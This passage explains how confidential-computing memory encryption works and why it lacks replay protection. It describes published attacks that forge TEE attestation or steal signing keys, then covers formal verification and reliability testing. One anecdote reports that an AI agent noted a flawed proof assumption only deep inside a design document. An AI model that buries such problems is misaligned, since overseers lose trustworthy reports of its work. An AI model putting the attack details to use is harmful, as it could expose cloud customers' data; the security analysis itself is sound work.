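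Memory protection can offer three guarantees. Secrecy means that an attacker cannot read the data, integrity means that the processor detects changes to it, and replay protection means that memory returns the latest value written. Integrity checks alone don't prevent replay, because an attacker can restore an old value together with its old check code, and the two still match.

Intel's original SGX offered all three. It kept a counter for each block of memory and protected the counters with a tree whose top stayed inside the processor. Every write changed a counter, so the same data encrypted differently each time. However, one read from memory could require several more to check the tree. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), this design protected at most 128 MB.

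Cloud servers needed far more protected memory. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021, explains that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. The server version, scalable SGX, protects up to 512 GB, which is 4,096 ($8^4$) times as much, so the tree would have needed four more levels. Intel removed the tree instead, leaving only a small encryption delay on each memory access. *SecScale* (2024) describes the result as much faster and more scalable, but without replay protection.

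The new encryption has no counter. The encrypted value depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

$$c = E_k(\text{address}, \text{data})$$

Engineers call this deterministic encryption, because equal data at the same address always gives equal ciphertext. The toy function from earlier can illustrate it. Let

$$E(\text{address}, \text{data}) = (31 \times \text{address} + 17 \times \text{data} + 7) \bmod 997$$

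where 7 plays the part of the secret key. At address 10, the value 0 becomes 317 and the value 1 becomes 334. An attacker who sees 317, then 334, then 317 again knows that the value changed and changed back, without decrypting anything. An attacker who can also get a program to write known values to address 10 can compile a dictionary and look up later values in it.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their comparison, writing that the encryption protects against a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, "not while the system is changing the data". The table below shows what protection each design offers against someone with access to the memory modules.

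| Design | Secrecy | Integrity | Replay protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX | Partial, because the encryption is deterministic | None by default, optional on newer processors | No |
| Intel TDX | Partial, for the same reason | Limited by default, with a stronger optional mode | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Partial, for the same reason | No | No |

TDX's default mode, logical integrity, marks which memory belongs to a trust domain, so ordinary software can't change that memory unnoticed. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a check code that depends on a secret key. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that each code covers 64 bytes.

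All four designs also use access controls to stop software from changing or replaying protected memory. On SEV-SNP, the processor consults the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each page of memory, and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a customer's pages. These controls work only if the processor has an accurate picture of its own memory and wiring. Researchers have found several ways to falsify that picture since 2024:

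| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Host software, usually with brief access to a memory module | About $10 | A tampered AMD virtual machine could show the approved measurement |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Host software and an interposer on DDR4 memory | About $50 | Could expose SGX attestation keys and revived the BadRAM forgery |
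| TEE.fail (2025) | Host software and an interposer on DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attackers could sign any SGX or TDX quote |
| DDRop (2026) | Host software and an interposer on DDR5 memory | Under $200 | A malicious TDX virtual machine could show the approved measurement |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host software and firmware | None | A genuine AMD report no longer showed that memory was protected |
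| Mior (2026) | Host software and firmware | None | Attackers could forge AMD reports |
| BadFuse (2026) | Host software and firmware | None | Attackers could sign reports for any firmware version on one AMD generation |

(DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and most new servers use DDR5.)

### Two addresses for the same memory

Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the firmware at startup. The BadRAM attack rewrites this chip's data so that the module reports twice its real size. If a 16 GB module reports 32 GB, an address in the upper half leads to the same physical memory as the address 16 GB below it. The RMP may protect the lower address while the hypervisor can still use the upper one.

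The hypervisor still couldn't decrypt the data there, but it could save old ciphertext and put it back later. On SEV-SNP, the researchers used this to replace a virtual machine's launch digest before AMD's secure processor signed it. A virtual machine with a backdoor therefore received a genuine report containing the approved software's measurement. Some memory modules leave the size chip unlocked, which could let an administrator carry out the attack without opening the server.

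AMD responded with firmware that looks for duplicate addresses at startup. Intel had anticipated the problem when it removed the tree, and Johnson and colleagues describe trusted firmware that checks for overlapping protected addresses at startup.

Battering RAM defeats these checks because its interposer behaves normally until they finish. After startup, the attacker flips a switch and the interposer redirects protected addresses to other locations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems using DDR4 memory for confidential computing, on both Intel and AMD processors.

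The consequences were worse for SGX than for SEV-SNP. SGX encrypts every enclave's memory with the same key, so if the interposer redirects an attacker's enclave to a victim's data, the data decrypts correctly. Intel (2025) accepts that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory, and that an attacker can use it against SGX attestation keys. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so the attacker had to replay old ciphertext, as with BadRAM.

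Intel says cryptographic integrity can provide extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors.

### TEE.fail and the stolen Intel key

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, described the first interposer attack on DDR5 servers in October 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from parts sold on second-hand marketplaces, using only tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

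The interposer is passive and could observe one memory channel on a server that had at least 16, so the team modified the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. This is possible under TDX and SGX because the host still manages memory, even though it can't read the protected parts.

Their main target was the Intel enclave that holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), with which a processor certifies its attestation keys. To sign a message, the enclave picks a new secret number $k$. The signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, that satisfy

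$$s\,k \equiv z + r\,d \pmod n$$

where $z$ is derived from the message's hash, $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. Everything here except $k$ and $d$ is public, so anyone who learns $k$ can calculate $d$. For example, if $s = 55$, $z = 40$, $r = 15$ and the attacker discovers that $k = 7$, then $55 \times 7 = 40 + 15d$ and $d$ must be 23.

The enclave's memory traffic revealed $k$. To save time, the signing code fills a table with precomputed values and then reads one entry for each group of bits in $k$. The researchers couldn't decrypt the entries, but they could recognise each one because the encryption was deterministic. They compiled a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched the later traffic against it to see which ones the code had used, which let them recover $k$ from a single signature.

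The processor had all its security updates, and Intel listed it as "UpToDate". With its PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The software described in such a report does not have to run inside a TEE, or even on an Intel processor.

The researchers tested the attack on real services. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting what they see. With forged evidence, a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in trust domains. They ran a language-model interface without TEE protection and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation using a report from a GPU in a different computer. The virtual machine's measured software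 normally ties the GPU's report to the right server, but that link can't be trusted when the TDX quote is forged.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The library's code was written to be "constant-time", meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. AMD had also added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires. This attack exposes a customer's own keys, whereas the Intel attack also lets the attacker forge evidence for other machines.

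Cryptographic integrity would not prevent TEE.fail, because check codes detect changes and the interposer makes none.

### DDRop and the forged launch measurement

DDR5's new command format blocks the address switching used in Battering RAM. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another way to tamper with DDR5 memory, by blocking some writes. The interposer introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the module's error signal. The module discards the command, the processor receives no error signal, and the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

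The interposer's parts cost $159, not counting labour, and installation takes minutes. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. After one visit to install it, the attacker can do everything else through software, so a technician could fit the board and a colleague elsewhere could use it months later.

On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take over the page tables that decide which memory a trust domain can reach. Intel's TDX module normally clears a new table by writing empty entries. If those writes are dropped, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the attacker's own trust domain can access any address in the server's memory. The researchers describe this step as completely reliable.

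They then demonstrated two attacks on attestation and secrecy, which differ in how far TDX's stronger mode helps:

| | Reading a victim's memory | Forging a launch measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose trust domain the attacker alters | The customer's | The attacker's own |
| What changes | A setting that allows debugging | MRTD, the launch measurement |
| Works with default logical integrity | Yes | Yes |
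| Works with cryptographic integrity | No | Yes |

In the first attack, the attacker overwrites part of the customer's control data. Without the customer's key, the attacker can't choose what the new contents decrypt to. The result is random, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The hypervisor can then copy the customer's memory unencrypted and restore the original control data, leaving no sign in the customer's attestation status. Cryptographic integrity prevents this because the attacker can't produce a valid check code without the customer's key.

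In the second attack, the attacker starts a malicious trust domain and changes its MRTD to that of approved software. The domain's control data is encrypted under the domain's own key, so the changed data decrypts properly and has valid check codes. The real TDX module then reports the false value, which is signed with the real signing key.

The company's key server could not detect this. The malicious virtual machine's firmware could also extend the runtime registers with the approved measurements, since TDX leaves those registers to the guest's software. The operator would receive the decryption key for the weights without using a genuine copy of the company's virtual machine.

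The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported the researchers' claim that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. The attack can also interfere with virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but the researchers forged evidence only on TDX.

### Attacks through AMD's internal network

An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the server. In an AMD server processor, an internal network called the Infinity Fabric carries reads and writes between the cores, the secure processor and memory. AMD lets the motherboard's firmware configure much of the routing, and the secure processor checks the configuration before it turns on SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that the operator controls that firmware and may be hostile.

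Fabricked exploited gaps in those checks. Misconfigured routing kept some of the secure processor's writes to the RMP from reaching memory. The secure processor continued as if it had set up the table, but without the table's protections, the hypervisor could access customers' memory. The effect is similar to DDRop's, but Fabricked alters settings instead of adding a circuit board.

*Mior* (September 2026), a successor, describes how an attacker can reroute the secure processor's reads and writes to a device they control. The device returns responses that pass the startup checks, while the real memory protections stay uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

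In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered Mior and an unrelated attack, *SKYFALL*, which uses flaws in how AMD processors predict where data is in their cache, the small fast memory inside the processor. Host software can use these flaws to recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the cache. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the data there is unencrypted. Unlike Mior, Skyfall doesn't let an attacker change memory or forge reports.

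These attacks matter more to most cloud customers than the interposers do. They are within the makers' stated threat model, and an attacker could carry them out remotely on many servers at once. They are also often easier to fix, because the makers can change firmware but not wiring.

### How firmware recovery works

If a flaw in old firmware lets attackers steal a processor's signing key, the corrected firmware needs a new key that the attackers can't calculate, and verifiers have to stop accepting the old key.

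AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, as described earlier, because AMD derives it from a chain of hashes. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware,

$$K_v = H^{\,255-v}(S)$$

where $S$ is the chip's root secret, $v$ is the firmware's security version, and $H^{\,255-v}$ means applying the hash function $255 - v$ times. Version 10 gets a secret hashed 245 times and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Someone who has stolen the secret for version 10 would have to reverse a hash to reach version 11. AMD publishes a separate certificate for each combination of versions, so a verifier can require version 11 and reject every report signed with the older key.

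Intel's certification keys also depend on the versions of the processor's security components. After a flaw is disclosed, the operator usually installs the update, obtains new certificates and attests again, a process Intel calls TCB recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists what operators must do on each family of processors after each disclosure. In August 2026, Intel disclosed flaws in the TDX module, rated them high in severity and released corrected firmware (Intel, 2026). A verifier that uses Intel's data will start to report machines without such a fix as out of date.

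AMD's chain protects newer versions only while $S$ stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted $S$ from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server generation to support SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the secure processor under an old firmware version, using a flaw that AMD had addressed in 2021 by raising the version number. That defence worked as intended, so this step gave them keys only for the lowest version.

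They then examined the fuses that store $S$, which are tiny circuit elements that the factory can permanently change from 0 to 1. The processor blocks reads of these fuses after startup, but Shen and Qin found that it didn't block writes. If writing a 1 to a fuse changes the key that the processor derives at its next startup, the fuse held a 0. Otherwise, it already held a 1. An attacker can recover all 256 bits of $S$ this way, one at a time.

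This process destroys the chip's copy of the secret by setting every fuse to 1, but the attacker has the original value and no longer needs the chip. Shen and Qin can sign reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released, so raising the minimum version doesn't help. Signing reports with a cloud provider's own key, as some providers do, doesn't help either, because AMD delivers that key to the processor through a channel protected by the chip's key.

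AMD acknowledged the first flaw and published a security brief in May 2026. Its later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks this way of running code on the secure processor. A verifier that still accepts Milan processors needs something other than the signature to rule out forged evidence.

### Why one stolen key affects every relying party

A typical verifier accepts any quote whose certificates lead to Intel's root key, no matter who owns the processor. SC Media noted in its report on the relay attacks on attested TLS that the protocol verifies software integrity but not the server's location.

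An attacker can therefore impersonate the company's rented server without tampering with it. They can buy an Intel server, take as long as they like to extract its key at home, and then use the key to sign evidence for a machine in any data centre. An administrator with only remote access to the company's server could run the company's software in an ordinary virtual machine, attach a quote forged with the extracted key, and read everything in memory.

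Some services make the damage worse by sharing a secret among all their machines. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million when Chuang and colleagues attacked it, gives every participating enclave the same master key. Without forging a quote, the researchers extracted a private key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

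A maker can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject that certificate. But the maker must first learn which key was stolen. A quote forged with the key is cryptographically the same as a genuine one, and a careful thief will not publish the key. The most visible clue might be one processor's identity appearing in two places at once, which a verifier can notice only if it keeps records.

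Firmware recovery does little to stop physical attacks. It would replace the key that a TEE.fail attacker had stolen, but the attacker would still have the server and the interposer and could extract the new key. Chuang and colleagues expect the problem to last for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel said it can't change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update.

### The dispute over physical access

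Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as vulnerabilities in their products. Intel says its memory encryption provides only limited secrecy and no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access, so it assigned no vulnerability identifiers to the DDR4 attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the DDR5 work doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope.

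The chip makers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. Intel published the limits of scalable SGX more than four years before TEE.fail, in a comparison that lists "No" for integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. In October 2025, after the security company Fortanix had suggested an attack using an interposer capable of replay, Intel also excluded such interposers from its threat model. DDRop demonstrated such an attack almost a year later. Large data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks, so an attacker who wants to fit an interposer has to enter the building and risk being caught, rather than exploit a software flaw from another country. Full replay protection would also have made the products slower or limited them to small amounts of memory, and many customers might then have used no protection at all.

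But customers often buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the company that employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". They list three ways an attacker could get access: an insider such as a technician or contractor, tampering with parts during delivery, and a government order. A guard wouldn't stop a technician whose job is to replace memory modules, and would have to admit officials with a valid order.

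The gap is widest in blockchain services. Chuang and colleagues note that many of these let anyone join with a server at any location, as long as it passes attestation. The operator might keep the server in a bedroom and could profit directly from reading its memory. The hardware makers assume that the operator will physically protect the server, while the services assume that the hardware will protect users from the operator, so neither provides physical security.

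If a company renting a server trusts the cloud provider as an organisation but worries about hackers and administrators with remote access, TDX and SEV-SNP suit its needs, as long as it limits which machines it accepts. If it believes the provider might try to copy the weights, current memory encryption doesn't justify sending the key to decrypt them, because the weights might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the equipment for a physical attack costs less than $1,000.

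### Known machines, known places and better memory

The quickest improvement is to accept evidence only from listed processors. A key taken from an attacker's own server then fails the check, even though Intel certified it. Intel recommends a version of this, in which platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, and Sakurai's TEE Anchor, described earlier, works similarly. If the list has 50 servers, the company only has to worry about attacks on those 50 machines instead of on every compatible processor ever sold.

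The list doesn't protect the 50 servers. If the operator fits an interposer to one of them, that server's processor is still on the list. The company would need some other assurance about the hardware, such as an independent inspection and tamper-evident seals on the case.

Proof of location aims to show that a processor is in a professional data centre without requiring each customer to keep a list of approved processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking a confidential virtual machine's evidence to a TPM quote from the same physical server. The cloud company can certify its TPMs, so a matching pair shows that the virtual machine is running on that company's hardware. After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. This is a large improvement for them because anonymous operators can no longer take part from home. However,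 it again requires trust in a cloud company, which some of these services had wanted to avoid. The link also depends on a TPM, which has its own physical weaknesses.

Customers can also ask operators to turn on cryptographic integrity where the processor supports it. This should block Battering RAM's redirection and DDRop's debugging attack. The forged launch measurement would still work, so cryptographic integrity protects virtual machines that are already running better than it protects the decision to release a key.

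Lasting protection against replay requires different hardware. A tree like the original SGX's would work but becomes slow for large memories. SecDDR, a research design from 2023, avoids the tree by adding a small amount of logic to the memory module. The processor and the module keep matching counters and use them to encrypt the check codes sent between them. An old message fails the check because the counters have since advanced, and a dropped write leaves the counters mismatched, so later reads fail too. In simulation, SecDDR performed within 1% of memory with encryption alone.

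That figure suggests that replay protection need not be too slow to use, although a simulation can't show what the extra circuits would cost or how reliably they would work in thousands of servers. SecDDR would stop DDRop's dropped writes, but it wouldn't stop TEE.fail if the data were still encrypted deterministically, because an interposer could still recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues say that encrypting large memories without this weakness needs more research. Both changes would require new processors, and SecDDR would also need new memory modules, so servers already in use will continue to depend on lists, inspections and guards.

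## Why a verified state does not guarantee correct behaviour

Even if nobody has fitted an interposer or stolen a key, and the law firm's server passes every check, the evidence shows only which firmware, kernel, serving program and weights the server loaded. The serving program might still mix up two customers' conversations when their requests arrive in the same millisecond. If it has this bug, so does every server with the same software, and all of them will pass attestation.

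Haldar, Chandra and Franz described this gap in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), when the technology was new. People want to know how a remote program will behave, but attestation only certifies which program is running, so they have to take the vendor's word for its behaviour. Haldar and colleagues wrote that cryptography "is good at certifying entities" but unsuitable for certifying behaviour.

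One proposal is to run the program inside a trusted virtual machine for a language such as Java. At a remote party's request, the virtual machine would check or enforce particular properties of the program. For instance, it could confirm that the program handles input and output only through an interface that forbids arbitrary network connections. It could also monitor the program while it runs. Unlike property-based attestation, this needs no outside certifier, because the virtual machine checks the program.

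An ordinary signed hash still has to identify the virtual machine, so people have to trust the virtual machine and everything beneath it. Haldar and colleagues also say the method doesn't work for native code, meaning instructions compiled for a particular processor. Native code performs most of the computation in a model server, so their design would leave much of the server unchecked.

### Rice's theorem and finite machines

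No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it can ever leak a prompt. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program leaks the prompt. For any program $P$, we could write a program $Q$ that runs $P$, discards its output, and then sends the prompt to an outside address. $Q$ leaks the prompt if and only if $P$ eventually finishes, so the tool's answer about $Q$ would reveal whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist. Donaldson (2026) notes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the same argument applies to most interesting verification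 problems when a program's memory has no limit.

Engineers can still verify some software, because the theorem rules out only a tool that gives a correct answer for every program. They can use a tool that sometimes returns "don't know", or prove a result about one particular program. A company can refuse to run anything its tools can't handle, and engineers can write the serving program in a style that makes it easier to prove correct.

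Real machines also have finite memory. A finite machine left to itself must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle a checker could examine every state. But 80 GB of GPU memory contains $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ bits, which gives

$$2^{6.4 \times 10^{11}}$$

possible states, a number with about 193 billion digits. Even 16 bytes of memory would take almost 11 trillion years to check at a billion billion states per second.

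Verification tools avoid checking every state individually by grouping similar states or describing huge sets of them with one formula. Donaldson, who worked on such tools for years, notes that grouping can produce false alarms and that some tools are so fragile that renaming a variable can make a successful proof fail.

### How much testing a reliability claim needs

Testing is simpler than proof because it only requires running the program. Donaldson moved from proofs to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of random inputs, because fuzzing quickly found real bugs in systems with millions of lines of code. But a long run without failures supports only a limited claim about reliability.

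Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda_0$, the tester needs enough failure-free hours that a program failing at rate $\lambda_0$ would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving them:

$$e^{-\lambda_0 t} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{3.0}{\lambda_0}$$

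The most critical aircraft systems must typically have fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Supporting a claim that a system meets this requirement through testing takes about $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free hours, or 342,000 machine-years. With 10,000 machines, the test would last 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time. The test inputs would also have to represent real use.

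Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the level of reliability that life-critical software requires. They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions of a program and relies on them failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the strictest reliability requirements may exceed what engineers can build, but more often exceed what anyone can demonstrate.

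A model server rarely needs aircraft-level reliability. A tester needs 30,000 failure-free hours to show that a server fails less than once in 10,000 hours, and 100 servers can accumulate those hours in 12.5 days. Testing is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often a server crashes in normal use. But frequent updates make stronger claims difficult. If 10,000 servers run one firmware release for 30 days without a failure, the operator can claim a rate below about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, though by then the next monthly release is ready to replace that firmware.

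The statistics are least useful against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the inputs. If only one 8-byte value triggers a bug, a random test has about a 1 in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ chance of finding it. An attacker who has studied the code can send that value on the first attempt.

Tests can also miss a bug because of the environment they run in. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, studied xv6, a small teaching operating system that its developers had tested only on an emulator. The emulator turned on a certain memory feature by default, but on hardware that followed the official specification, the feature would have started switched off. The kernel couldn't have handled the resulting interruptions, and no number of tests on the emulator would have exposed this.

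### What the seL4 proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, within its assumptions. The best-known example for system software is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs). In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as specified. They later extended the proof to the compiled binary for some configurations. They also proved that the kernel prevents one application from changing or learning another's data without authorisation.

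Verifying seL4 took a great deal of work for a small program. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, counted 8,700 lines of C in the original kernel, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof had 200,000 lines. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new research. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now puts the proofs at 1.3 million lines. Changes also took a lot of work, and Donaldson mentions a new kernel feature that took about one person-year to re-verify.

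According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. They have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the startup code. The comparison is useful because both kinds of code belong to the same project. These results come from the project itself, but anyone can inspect the proofs.

The guarantee still depends on several assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists in unusual detail. Several of them would be a problem on an AI server:

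| Assumption | Difficulty on an AI server |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it | The operator can open the case, and some chips are faulty |
| The startup code (about 1,200 lines) and handwritten assembly are correct | An error there can undermine the verified C code |
| Devices that access memory directly don't misbehave | GPUs, network cards and drives all access memory directly |
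| The hardware model includes every way that information can leak | The model leaves out timing, so a program might infer a secret from how long an operation takes |

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) presents ongoing work on time protection, which is meant to deal with such leaks.

Configuration also matters, because the full proof doesn't cover every version of seL4. The developers have found defects in unverified versions that use several processor cores or Intel's virtualisation features. A cloud server would normally need both, so a company couldn't assume that the full proof applied if it installed seL4 there.

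Even if every assumption holds, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. Suppose someone proves that the law firm's server never writes a prompt to disk. The server could still send every prompt over the network to a logging service. seL4's developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended.

### Verified components in the cloud

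Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a partly verified component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, into commercial servers. It is a small program beneath AWS's hypervisor that controls access to each virtual machine's memory, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and Becker, Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) put the total at 330,000. The proofs show that, for the operations they cover, one virtual machine's private data stays hidden from the others and they cannot change it.

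Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. That claim is too broad, because the proofs cover one component of the hypervisor, and mainly the operations that create, run and shut down virtual machines. They also assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct. Becker and colleagues list PCI device management among the parts they have yet to verify. Servers normally connect GPUs as PCI devices, so the existing proofs would leave out an important part of an AI server. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

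Intel's TDX module matters more directly to the company with the encrypted weights, whose virtual machine depends on it. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, tried six automatic tools on the module. They selected 22 of its 108 interface functions and wrote 418 narrow tasks, such as checking that a function returns the right error code for an invalid input. This took about 10 to 12 person-months.

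At least one tool solved 59% of the tasks. Three of the six tools solved none, largely because they couldn't handle the way firmware developers write C. For the function that finalises MRTD, the launch measurement, the tools solved only 7 of 29 tasks. A task was unsolved if no tool reached a correct answer within the memory limit and an hour of processor time, so an unsolved task doesn't mean the module has a bug. The study also left out information flow between trust domains, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that one customer's data can't reach another.

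Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* describes verifying real firmware as "not a solved problem". Much of the work still depends on expert review. Google (2023) reviewed the first version of TDX and found a serious bug in one of its signed code modules, which Intel fixed before the production release. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed a later version in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, with access to a live machine and help from Google's Gemini models.

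### AI-written proofs

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Donaldson considers the models of late 2025 a step change and explains that the task suits them because a proof checker, a conventional program, verifies every step. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, and the mistake wastes only time and computing power.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify the whole xv6 kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on several cores. It was not designed for verification. The project took 102 days, including developing a new framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines. Agents wrote almost 1.3 million of them, and other tools generated the rest.

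Even if both authors worked on nothing else, that is about seven person-months, compared with 25 person-years for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 figure includes designing the kernel and inventing methods that later projects could learn from. However, the xv6 proof goes further in one respect, since it covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, including the startup code and assembly that the seL4 proof assumes to be correct. Agents could also repair all the proofs within several hours of a change to the kernel, so frequent updates no longer rule out verification.

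Other projects provide similar evidence. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof language, reports that verifying a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in AI fees. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the number of goals by an average cost of $12.60 from other benchmarks.

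Deciding what to prove remains difficult. At one point, the xv6 project had a theorem that the file system would survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't show that a user's files would survive. The proof checker could not detect this problem, because the proof itself was correct. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether any work remained unfinished.

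To know exactly what the final theorem means, a reader has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and a 21,212-line processor model. The researchers also found an error in that model, which let one processor core restore access to a memory page that another core had just withdrawn.

The proof effort also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One bug could make the processor execute leftover instructions from an earlier program after the kernel had loaded a new one, even though a hash of the new program's file would have been correct.

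The final theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds or rule out data leaking between processes. The law firm would want both guarantees, but it would care most about preventing leaks.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Proofs about software generally assume that the processor calculates correctly, but a small proportion of processors don't. Engineers use the term silent data corruption for wrong results that trigger no error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes permanent faults to manufacturing defects that escape testing, hidden defects that become active early in a chip's life, and wear.

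Unlike the Rowhammer attacks described earlier, these errors need no attacker. Attestation can't reveal them, because the chip is genuine and its software is intact. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch a wrong calculation either, because it only protects stored values. If the processor calculates that 2 + 2 is 5, the memory stores 5 as a valid result.

Meta found that about 1 in 1,000 of its machines was affected, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). The paper also gives an expected frequency of one event every one to two weeks in large training runs. Google published a similar estimate for training its first Gemini models. If Meta's rate applies to GPU servers and faults occur independently, a training run on 2,048 servers has about an 87% chance of including at least one faulty machine.

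A cluster of 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each would have 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used to train Llama 3. That run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Interruptions are expensive, but engineers at least know that something has failed and can restart from a saved copy. A GPU with a silent fault keeps contributing wrong numbers. *LLM-PRISM* describes how such faults can disturb gradients, the corrections that training applies to a model's weights. A hash of the finished weights would correctly identify the damaged model but would not reveal the damage.

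Researchers who test a model's resilience by flipping one bit at a time could miss much of what a faulty chip does. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU, using more than three million simulator hours. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, and some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or a value that isn't a number.

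Operators can run calculations with known answers on each chip, but these tests may miss a fault that appears only with certain data. Operators can also repeat important work on another machine and compare the results, which doubles the computation for that work.

### A hash of the weights and the model's answers

Even with correct hardware and a verified serving program, the customer would have to judge the model itself. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to produce serving software with machine-checked proofs. Model serving is a promising target because its specification is unusually clear. The model calculates each next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. A successful proof would show that the software calculates this function correctly despite its optimisations for speed, but not that the function gives good legal advice.

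A hash of the weights identifies the function a model computes, but nobody can tell from the weights how that function will behave on every prompt. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody can read the answer from them. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens each. A developer who tests a million of them has covered a tiny fraction, and has to assume that the model behaves similarly on the rest.

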